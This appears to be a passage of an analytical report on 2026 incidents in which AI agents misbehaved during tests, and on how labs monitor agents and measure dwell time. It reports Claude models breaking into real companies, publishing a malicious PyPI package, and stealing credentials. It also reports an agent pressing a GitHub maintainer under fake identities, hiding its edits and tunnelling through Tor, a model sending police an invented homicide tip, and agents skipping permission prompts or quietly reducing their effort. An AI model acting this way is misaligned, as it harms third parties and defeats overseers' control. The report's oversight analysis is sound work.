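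In late May the warning came from people rather than a monitor, so none of this would necessarily have helped. OpenAI is adding a procedure for such cases to its incident response plan. The procedure will cover employees' observations as well as automated alerts, and will list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also name the teams that must take part in a response and the people with authority to halt or resume a test. In August OpenAI was still developing the list and gave no date for finishing it.

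## Claude's undetected intrusions during cybersecurity tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January. Anthropic had held the transcripts all along without noticing the intrusions, and the affected organisations it first reached hadn't noticed them either.

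### Four incidents in one partner's tests

All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

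Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) adds the fourth incident and examines the other three more closely.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four runs. It had failed to get the flag from its fictional target and found that this company had almost the same name. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. In all four runs, its reasoning showed that it recognised the company was real.

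Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It uploaded a malicious package under that name to PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside systems ran it, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used that company's stolen credentials to enter its database.

The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it recognised that the company was real.

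In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the test with a command provided for this, but a fault in Anthropic's test software made the command fail. The model tried to quit seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. Each failed attempt to quit was a sign that the test had broken. The transcript recorded every attempt, but no one responded.

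### Dwell time as a range

Anthropic has published at most the month of each run, so dwell time can only be estimated as a range. An April run that Anthropic discovered on 24 July went unnoticed for 114 days if it began on 1 April and 85 days if it began on 30 April. For the January run, the shortest possible interval is from 31 January to 1 August, and the longest is from 1 January to 31 August.

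| Model | Month of the run | Dwell time | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 182 to 242 days | The model used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably April | 85 to 114 days | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Unpublished, April at the earliest | 114 days at most | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Probably June | 24 to 53 days | The model recognised a real company |

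Anthropic does not say which incident took place in April, but Opus 4.7 is the oldest of the three models it named in July. The June date comes from the internal model's reasoning, which gives June as the current date, and Casar's letter also refers to a June incident. For Opus 4.7, the last column describes the run Anthropic studied most closely.

No person stopped any of these attacks, which makes response time hard to define. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day before it identified the incidents, so the response time from identification to the halt is negative. But some of the models' changes remained after the runs ended. The internal model had placed a remote-control script on the company's system, and Opus 4.6 had changed settings on its victim's machine to make access easier. Containment would have to include removing the script and reversing the settings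 changes, and Anthropic gives no dates for either.

Anthropic reached two of the organisations on 27 July, a notification delay of three days. It was still trying to reach the third on 30 July, and by 9 September it had notified everyone affected, including the victim of the January run.

In the January run, Opus 4.6 reached the internet by the same route that the internal model later used, so the route was open for at least 173 days, from the end of January to 23 July. If somebody had read the January transcript within a month, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed the route well before June.

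### Complete transcripts, partial review

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts after the tests had finished.

Anthropic has not published the size of the sample, but rare events are easy to miss with a sample of almost any size. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it searched, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. If the automated review detected only half of the intrusions in its sample, the chance of finding at least one with a 10% sample would have been 26%.

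The transcripts could also mislead a reviewer. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without the surrounding reasoning, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly interpreted incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%, and described 72% of it as part of the simulation. The transcripts therefore contained evidence that the system was real, alongside confident explanations of why that evidence didn't matter. Anthropic found that this reasoning would also have misled one of its newer offline monitors.

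Checking network traffic would have avoided the problem. These environments should have had no internet access, so a connection from one to an outside address was an anomaly regardless of what the model believed. Such a test needs only a connection to the AI model, so an alert on any other connection should produce few false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs and transcripts more thoroughly.

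Whether an alert would have prevented the damage depends on how much time it left. Anthropic numbers the actions in each transcript and says that the runs involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. If the actions were evenly spaced, the warning times would have been roughly these:

| Model | Early sign | Serious harm begins | Actions between | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
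| Mythos 5 | Reaches the internet, action 30 | Publishes the package, about action 1,395 | 1,365 of 1,881 | 7 to 25 hours |
| Internal model | Tests whether the internet is real, action 597 | Starts breaking into other systems, action 772 | 175 of 1,329 | 1 to 5 hours |
| Opus 4.7 | Finds the real company, action 1,816 | Starts downloading users' email addresses, action 1,841 | 25 of 2,074 | 7 to 25 minutes |

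An analyst who took an hour to respond could have stopped Mythos 5 long before it published anything, and probably the internal model too, but would have been too late to stop Opus 4.7. Only an automatic block, like the one Anthropic has since built, could reliably have protected that company's users.

### How PyPI responded within an hour

PyPI's own security systems removed Mythos 5's package automatically. Anthropic's July post says it was available for roughly an hour. The September assessment originally said about 90 minutes, but a correction the next day changed this to less than an hour. Anthropic may have taken as long as 114 days to notice the upload.

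PyPI had two advantages over Anthropic. It was looking for malicious packages, a familiar threat, and its system could remove one without waiting for a person to open an alert. Anthropic had no automatic check that could stop this test, and apparently nobody was reading the results.

The package was up for less than an hour, but 15 systems ran it in that time. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in closed-off environments to check them for malware. No ordinary users seem to have been affected, so the number is less alarming than it first looked. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials to the model during the check, and removing the package could not undo that.

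The removal also did not stop Mythos 5, which started preparing a second malicious package and was still working on it when the session timed out. PyPI had removed the first package but had no control over the agent that uploaded it. Similarly, when Sophos blocked Codex's download commands, Codex tried others.

Anthropic also didn't learn about the incident from PyPI's detection, and contacted PyPI only after its own search in July. An outsider can often see that something is malicious without knowing whose agent did it, especially if the agent registered an account under an invented identity. In that case, the responsible organisation's dwell time continues even after someone else has detected the attack and removed the visible part of it.

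In July, Anthropic reached two of the organisations that Claude had broken into. Neither had detected the activity or contacted Anthropic. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruders and had the address of an OpenAI server. Anthropic had no such victim to compare findings with, and might not have learned of the intrusions without its own search.

### What the searches could find

Anthropic has described several retrospective reviews, which differ in what they covered.

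| Review | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August, internal tests | Recent internal evaluations of unreleased models | Misconfigurations that models had used, with no outside system compromised |
| August, transcripts for METR | A set that the July search had missed | The January incident |
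| After the January incident came to light | About 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four incidents and nothing similar or worse |

The July search covered only the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had identified as relevant, so the three incidents it found were not the complete count. To disclose the incidents quickly, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search its records, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The January incident was in that set. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the research group that also examined OpenAI's agents.

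In the terms used for alerts, the July search had a gap in monitoring coverage. It could not find intrusions in transcripts it did not include, however accurate it was on the others. When such a search finds no intrusions, that result applies only to the records searched, and someone has to check separately that the list of records is complete. In this case the check happened by accident, because an outside investigator needed the files.

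The next search was over 3,000 times as large. It covered all the transcripts of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, along with many non-cybersecurity tests, training environments and other records. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9% of the total), which Claude then reviewed.

This is much better evidence that Anthropic's records hold few other intrusions of this kind, but it has weaknesses. The first stage discarded about 472 million transcripts, and no later stage checked them. An agent that reaches the outside through an internal server, as OpenAI's agents did, might also leave fewer recognisable addresses in its transcript.

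The second stage depends on Claude's judgement. The search re-found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would do the same about one time in 20. The four were also probably among the easier ones to find, because earlier searches had already found them. Anthropic could estimate the detection rate more reliably by planting altered copies of intrusion transcripts among the 481 million. If the search caught 60 out of 60 varied examples, Anthropic could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of intrusions like those it planted.

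The last weakness is the severity threshold. Anthropic reported no other case "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones. A month later, Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, reported that the company had disclosed its agents' meddling with government websites during testing. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic judged those cases less severe, but the disclosure would have surprised anyone who took the September result to mean there were no other incidents.

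A quick review can also find the right transcripts but misinterpret them. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, saying that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. If detection requires a correct verdict on whether an intrusion occurred, Anthropic had detected the intrusions by 24 July, but it did not reach its present view of why they happened until September.

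The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only once it knows about the incident, and uses the huge scan to show how expensive it is to find out. The scan was probably expensive, but it found none of the four incidents first. The July search, a small fraction of the size, found three of them within about a day. If Anthropic had run that search at the start of every month, those three would have gone unnoticed for a month or so at most.

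### Casar's criticism and METR's investigation

In a letter of 2 September, Casar complains that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. He adds that nothing in Anthropic's reply to his first letter suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

In its July post, Anthropic presents the discovery more favourably, calling the search "proactive" and contrasting it with OpenAI's case, and points out that the affected organisations had not detected anything. This is partly fair, since no victim or journalist forced Anthropic to look. But the search was a response to another company's disclosure, and Anthropic's routine monitoring had found nothing in the months before it. Anthropic also concedes in the post that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. With that concession and its 31 August admission about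 sampling, Anthropic had effectively accepted Casar's point before he sent the second letter.

Casar's word "ever" is harder to assess. Anthropic was expanding its monitoring during 2026 and might eventually have extended it to old tests. There is no evidence that it had planned to do so before OpenAI's announcement.

Casar also asked what period and which models the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not confirm this when it replied on 24 August. A week later it disclosed a fourth incident, the one from January, which it had found at some point in August. The exact date of that discovery is unpublished, so it is unclear whether Anthropic already knew of the incident when it replied to Casar.

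Another of his questions, which bears directly on dwell time, was whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, including unexpected network traffic. Anthropic had said in July that neither company knew of the misconfiguration until the search. That does not rule out an observation like the one OpenAI's staff made in May. If there was one, Anthropic's case, like OpenAI's, needs two measurements of dwell time.

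METR may be able to establish the exact date of each run and who, if anyone, looked at the logs. Its agreement with Anthropic, announced on 9 September, covers all four incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic allows to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers would also have employee-level access to internal systems.

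By early December METR had published no findings on the four incidents, so the account of how Anthropic missed the intrusions still comes almost entirely from Anthropic. On 20 October METR published a separate review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based it solely on Anthropic's August risk report and describe it as relatively lightweight.

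### The UK AI Security Institute's three days

While Anthropic was notifying the victims of Claude's intrusions, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing seven models on a capture-the-flag challenge, which it ran 122 times in total. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

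In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

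On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

| | Anthropic, incidents disclosed in July | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs searched or reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
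| What led to detection | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | An alert on network traffic |
| Dwell time | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | About 2 to 3½ days |
| Response | Tests stopped on the first day of the search, after the attacks had ended | All runs ended within an hour of the alert |
| Detection to public disclosure | 6 days | 7 days |

Detection was harder for AISI than for Irregular in one respect. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so only unusual outside connections could stand out, whereas any outside connection from Irregular's environments was wrong. But AISI ran the test on its own systems, where its security team could see the traffic, and 122 runs are far easier to review than 141,006.

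The detection also depended partly on luck, because the agent set off the alert by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without those restrictions, the agent might have carried on over an ordinary connection, which AISI's general monitoring was less likely to flag. AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and that this could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The maintainer had recognised the code as malicious but didn't know that it came from a government test, so that discovery, like PyPI's, didn't stop the agent.

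AISI's figure of two to three and a half days covers only the incident it found. In August it was still auditing older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and an old case could lengthen its record as the January run lengthened Anthropic's. AISI's own transcripts also show a limit of the search of 481 million transcripts, since a company that searches every transcript it holds can still miss what its models did on someone else's computers. The September assessment explicitly excludes the AISI incident, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed only on 23 October.

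## The false homicide tip sent to Philadelphia police

On Saturday 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing during a test. The test was unrelated to the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic began searching for intrusions five days later. The model did not break into any systems, and a spam filter stopped the tip from reaching investigators. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what had happened and another nine to tell the police.

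### An example task on a random web page

The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic had released the year before. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the model was supposed to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information about unsolved killings. Filling in the tip form is an obvious task for such a page.

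Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", naming a street it had read on the page. The page did not describe a perpetrator.

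Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists it as an instance of a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website "when it should not have". That makes it an anomaly, but a monitor that compared the transcript with the written instructions could easily have judged the action acceptable, because the model had broken no explicit rule unless a false statement to the police counts as "destructive".

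The other behaviours in the report are exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a web-reading tool's limits. Anthropic attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, where Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The tip doesn't fit that explanation well, because the model faced no obstacle and was finishing a task it had set itself. Anthropic is changing its training to make such misbehaviour less likely, but training a model to stop at obstacles might not prevent it from inventing a witness.

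### 72 days to notice and nine to tell

| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its cybersecurity tests for intrusions | 5 |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the results of a much larger search | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the tip | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Anthropic and the police meet | 82 |
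| 9 October | The police and Anthropic make the case public | 83 |

The discovery date, 28 September, comes from the police, who were relaying what Anthropic had told them. It appears in the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP story, and in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). AFP and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) report that Anthropic first notified the police on 7 October. Landymore gives 8 October, which was the day of the meeting.

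Dwell time was therefore 72 days, and the notification delay was nine days. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", which combines the two and slightly understates the total of 81 days. About 89% of that total passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of the incident.

A notification delay includes the time someone needs to confirm from the transcript that the action happened, work out who was affected, decide to tell them, get approval to contact them and find the right person. In this case the first two steps should have been quick, since the transcript would show which site the model had visited and the site belonged to the police. Anthropic took only three days to reach two of the organisations that Claude had broken into in the earlier tests, although those cases were more complicated.

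Anthropic has not explained the nine-day delay. It was also preparing a report on several kinds of incident, notifying other government agencies and briefing the White House. The police heard two days before the report came out, so Anthropic may have delayed the notice to fit its publication schedule. Gathering the cases first gives an agency one complete account instead of a series of corrections, but a short message would have been enough for the police to find the tip and make sure that nobody was acting on it. If the filter had let the tip through, investigators could have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist.

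Dwell time and notification delay need separate targets because different people control them. Dwell time depends on how many transcripts the monitoring team reviews, how soon it reviews them and what it looks for. Notification delay depends mostly on whoever can approve a message to an outsider, often a lawyer or an incident manager. Suppose Anthropic had aimed to review every test with live internet access within seven days, and to tell affected organisations within three days of a discovery. Meeting only the three-day target would have cut the total delay from 81 days to 75, while meeting only the seven-day target would have cut it to 16.

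A single target for the total would hide this difference. It would also give the person in charge of notification little reason to hurry once the monitoring team had used up the time. With separate targets, however, that person can look faster by delaying the company's formal declaration of a discovery. The start time for notification should therefore come from the review system's record of when somebody first judged the transcript to be a problem.

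### What the spam filter stopped

The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police department's Real-Time Crime Center, which vets tips, according to The Straits Times. Landymore reports that staff there would have treated it as a possible lead to check, not as a fact. The incident tested only the spam filter, so nobody knows whether the vetting would have caught an invented sighting that named a real street.

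The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed the best chance that an outsider would notice the tip and ask where it came from. Fortune reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and only then found it in the website's records. By contrast, PyPI, the Python software registry, had at least recognised that Claude's package was malicious when it removed the package.

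A case with little harm can be a better test of monitoring than a serious one, because the victim of a serious incident may alert the company. Hugging Face's findings, for example, eventually helped OpenAI identify its own agents. When nothing visibly goes wrong, the dwell time ends only if the company itself looks. The false tip worked rather like a planted test event, with a known start date and a surviving record, and it took 72 days to get a response.

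The length of the gap would matter even if each submission were unlikely to do harm. The police say that Anthropic shut down the automated process after discovering the tip, which suggests that the process could have kept submitting forms until then. If, for illustration, such a process sent one sensitive form a day and each had a 5% chance of causing real trouble, the chance of avoiding trouble would be about 70% over a week and about 2% over 72 days.

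Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal and considers them much less severe than Claude's earlier intrusions. Both judgements seem right for the tip, but its impact was limited largely by a filter that Anthropic did not run and had no reason to rely on.

### Why a search for intrusions would miss it

Anthropic had searched its transcripts several times between the submission and the discovery. The July search almost certainly did not include this run, because it covered only cybersecurity tests. In August, Anthropic also ran monitors over other kinds of recent internal evaluations, but only those of pre-release models, and Haiku 4.5 had already been released.

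The search of about 481 million transcripts, reported on 9 September, could have included the run. Anthropic describes that collection as containing "many non-cyber evaluations", but this doesn't establish whether the run was among them. If it was, the first-stage filter for internet access should have flagged it, since the purpose of the test was to browse the web. Claude would then have reviewed the transcript and either judged it harmless or rated it less severe than the four intrusions.

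A reviewer looking for intrusions would have found little evidence. The model was meant to have internet access, and it used a public form as any visitor could, without a stolen password or a software flaw. The action was wrong because of what the message said and who would read it, and neither looks suspicious in a network log.

The real-time classifier that Anthropic built in August has the same limitation. It looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, and this model did none of those things.

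Finding this sort of action requires a different search. A reviewer could start by listing every form that a model submitted to an outside website, then check what it wrote against what it had been told. That might produce many harmless results, such as site searches and newsletter sign-ups, but limiting the search to addresses ending in ".gov" would have missed PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Reading the text of each submission is slower but more reliable, and an AI model could do most of it. The reviewing model would need to check whether the statement was true and whether a real person might act on it, as well as whether the agent had permission to be on the site.

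### The police's criticism and the internet cut-off

The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said their own safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide. They also want Anthropic to prevent its tests from affecting city systems without the city's knowledge. Faster reporting alone would not meet that demand, since even a notice on the same day would have come after the tip.

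The criticism is fair, particularly about detection. Anthropic had known since July that its monitoring of evaluations was inadequate. It admitted this publicly on 31 August, but the tip went unnoticed for the next four weeks. In Anthropic's favour, the company found the case in an internal review and reported it to the police department, which would probably never have learned of it otherwise.

Anthropic shut down the process that had sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access is to stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. After the July incidents, Anthropic had made isolation from the internet the default for cybersecurity tests. The October decision extended the restriction to tests that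 nobody had thought of as dangerous.

Cutting off access to live websites is a sensible way to contain a problem when a company doesn't know how often its monitors miss it, because a model can't submit a form to a website it can't reach. However, tests of web browsing become less realistic, since a copy of a website may not behave like the original. The cut-off applies to evaluations, but Anthropic's report also covers internal use of Claude, so employees' agents could still do similar things on live websites.

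The amount of testing needed depends on what Anthropic accepts as "reliably". To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than one in 100 such actions, Anthropic would have to plant about 300 varied examples and the monitor would have to catch every one. Those examples should include actions that break no written rule, or the monitor may pass the test and still miss the next false tip. An offline monitor that flagged the transcript the next morning would have cut the dwell time to one day, but only a blocking monitor, or a test environment that intercepts outgoing forms, would have kept the tip from reaching the police.

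### Deadlines that start at discovery

No incident-reporting law seems to have required Anthropic to tell anyone about the tip. The most likely candidate is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The Act defines these mostly in terms of death, injury and increased risk of catastrophe, and a false tip in a spam folder is far from meeting that definition. Data breach laws don't seem to apply either, since the police found no sign that anyone had entered their systems or taken data.

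Even a law that covered the tip might not have made Anthropic act sooner. The California act allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. European data protection law allows 72 hours from the moment an organisation becomes aware of a breach. Neither period begins while the organisation is unaware. Here is how a 15-day deadline of this kind would treat three companies whose agents did the same thing on the same day:

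| Company | Discovers the incident | Reports it | Result under the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews transcripts every week | Day 5 | Day 21 | One day late |
| Finds it in a later review, as Anthropic did | Day 72 | Day 81 | Six days early |
| Never reviews transcripts | Never | Never | No deadline |

Only the company that told the victim first broke the rule. The company that never checks its records cannot be late, however many incidents they contain.

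Starting the deadline on the day of the incident would remove that advantage, but it would also lead some companies not to search their old transcripts. A company that found an eight-month-old intrusion would already have missed the deadline, so reporting it would mean admitting to a violation. Such a rule would discourage findings like Anthropic's discovery in August of the January intrusion.

US privacy rules for health data, known as HIPAA, offer a compromise. They treat a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If a regulator decided that reasonable diligence meant reviewing this test's transcripts within a week, a 15-day deadline would have run from 25 July to 9 August, and Anthropic's notice would have been 59 days late. It is hard to agree on what diligence requires for AI agents, because companies disagree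 about how much to monitor and most publish little about the monitoring they do.

A simpler addition would be to require every incident report to include the date of the action and the date the company discovered it. The police statement included both dates, so readers can calculate the 72 days between them. Anthropic gave no exact dates for Claude's earlier intrusions, so their dwell times remain estimates.

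## How AI laboratories monitor their own agents

Most of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests, which routine monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI largely did not cover. Both companies monitor the agents their employees use for everyday work, mainly coding, and have published some figures on this monitoring. The figures include a fair amount of detail about how much activity the monitors cover, but little about how soon anyone reads an alert or what happens as a result.

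### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi summarizes its section on monitoring in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the sampling rates in a table. Anthropic uses two Claude models as monitors. An output monitor reads only what the agent produced at a given step, while a full-context monitor also reads the prompt the agent was responding to.

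| Internal activity | Monitor | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output | All |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Steps that might have a real impact, from common coding agents | Full-context | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Full-context | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Full-context | 0.02%, not consistently |

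The full-context monitor also reads everything the output monitor flags. The system covers most internal users but excludes some non-coding uses.

The low percentages understate how much of an agent's work the full-context monitor reads. An agent's prompt normally contains the earlier steps of its run, so a monitor that reads a late step also reads the steps before it. Suppose an agent does something wrong at step 500 of 1,000, and the monitor reads a random 0.2% of steps. The monitor has only a 0.2% chance of reading step 500, but about a 63% chance of reading that step or a later one, with the mistake still in the prompt. If the mistake comes at the last step, the chance is only 0.2%. This may be why, as ai.rud.is reports, roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the full-context monitor at some point.

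A filter then removes common kinds of false positive and summarises the rest. Researchers read about 50 runs a week by hand and escalate some. In thezvi's reading of the test results, the filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

Alert coverage depends on what counts as an alert. According to the newsletter savvymonk, an earlier version of the system produced roughly 10,000 positives a week. If every positive is an alert and the number has not changed, the 50 that people examine each week are about 0.5% of the total. If only positives that pass the filter count as alerts, coverage could be close to 100%, because 10,000 divided by 185 is 54. The two figures describe different versions of the system, so the match with 50 may be a coincidence.

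A filter that discards half of the real cases can still be useful. Suppose 20 of 10,000 weekly flags are real. Reviewers who read 50 flags at random would find one real case every ten weeks on average. If a filter cut the false flags from 9,980 to 54 and the real ones from 20 to 10, reviewers who read 50 of the remaining 64 would find about eight real cases a week. The risk, which thezvi also raises, is that the filter discards the same kind of case every time, so reviewers never see it.

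Anthropic has published some monitoring results as rates, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises those for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. Monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. It found no overtly malicious actions. Without the total number of outputs, readers can't tell how many cases these rates represent.

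The condensed section does not give the delay between an action and its review, the current number of alerts, how many of the 50 weekly runs researchers escalate, or what happened after they did. The delay matters most here because without it nobody outside Anthropic can estimate dwell time for the agents it does monitor.

### Three problems that raised no alert

The same Risk Report describes failures that Anthropic found by other means. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on those failures, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. One agent became uneasy about the task and wrote in the notebook that it had decided to polish existing methods instead of looking for new ones. Other agents read the note and did the same.

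The researchers were following automated scores, which looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook. Three days is quick compared with this year's other incidents, and the agents had written their decision down where anyone could read it. But detection still depended on someone knowing roughly how fast the work should go, and a less attentive researcher might have accepted the slower pace.

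In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission prompts switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission prompts. Offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

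In the longest failure, a classifier that should have blocked dangerous biology requests was off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all the contractors who rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges in that time. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifier would have flagged, so reviewers had no flags to check. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the stored conversations. The model flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing, and the company found no concerning misuse in them.

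A monitor produces zero alerts both when it has nothing to find and when it is switched off. Planted events can distinguish the two cases, and *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending known violations through such filters. One planted request a week would have exposed the fault within about a week, as long as someone was responsible for noticing that the expected alert was missing.

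### What OpenAI and others publish

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported much higher coverage, saying that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. It uses its most powerful models to review all of an agent's inputs, reasoning and actions. The monitor rates the severity of each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion and sends the more serious ones to people. In about five months, it reviewed tens of millions of runs. It found agents disguising commands and trying to upload files to the public internet, but found no sabotage or scheming.

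The 30-minute figure is the clearest published measure of delay at either company, but it is not a dwell time. It covers only the period from the end of an interaction to the monitor's classification of it. If an agent goes wrong one hour into a ten-hour run and the monitor reviews the run only after it finishes, the alert may come up to nine and a half hours later, and someone still has to open it.

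OpenAI's 99.9% figure also applies only to coding. No AI monitor was reading the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents were taking a test. The figure could therefore be accurate in July and still not cover the year's most serious incident. The remaining 0.1% comes mainly from bespoke or local set-ups, where unusual behaviour may be more likely, so it is not a random sample.

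In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, along with a framework for tracking and reporting them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework as a new process for reporting safety issues internally. *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found all six cases during training or evaluation over the preceding months. In one, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user, in order to have a web page to cite. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints. Chan doesn't date the actions or their discovery, so dwell time can't be calculated from this account. An analyst Chan quotes calls the framework a step in the right direction but notes that it is internal and voluntary.

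*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, identified published information about offline monitoring only from Anthropic and OpenAI. It concluded that outsiders could not assess how well either company's system worked. Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing harm. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how many then passed the later filters and reached a person. OpenAI had reported that its monitor caught everything employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence of the monitor's effectiveness if employees notice only the obvious cases.

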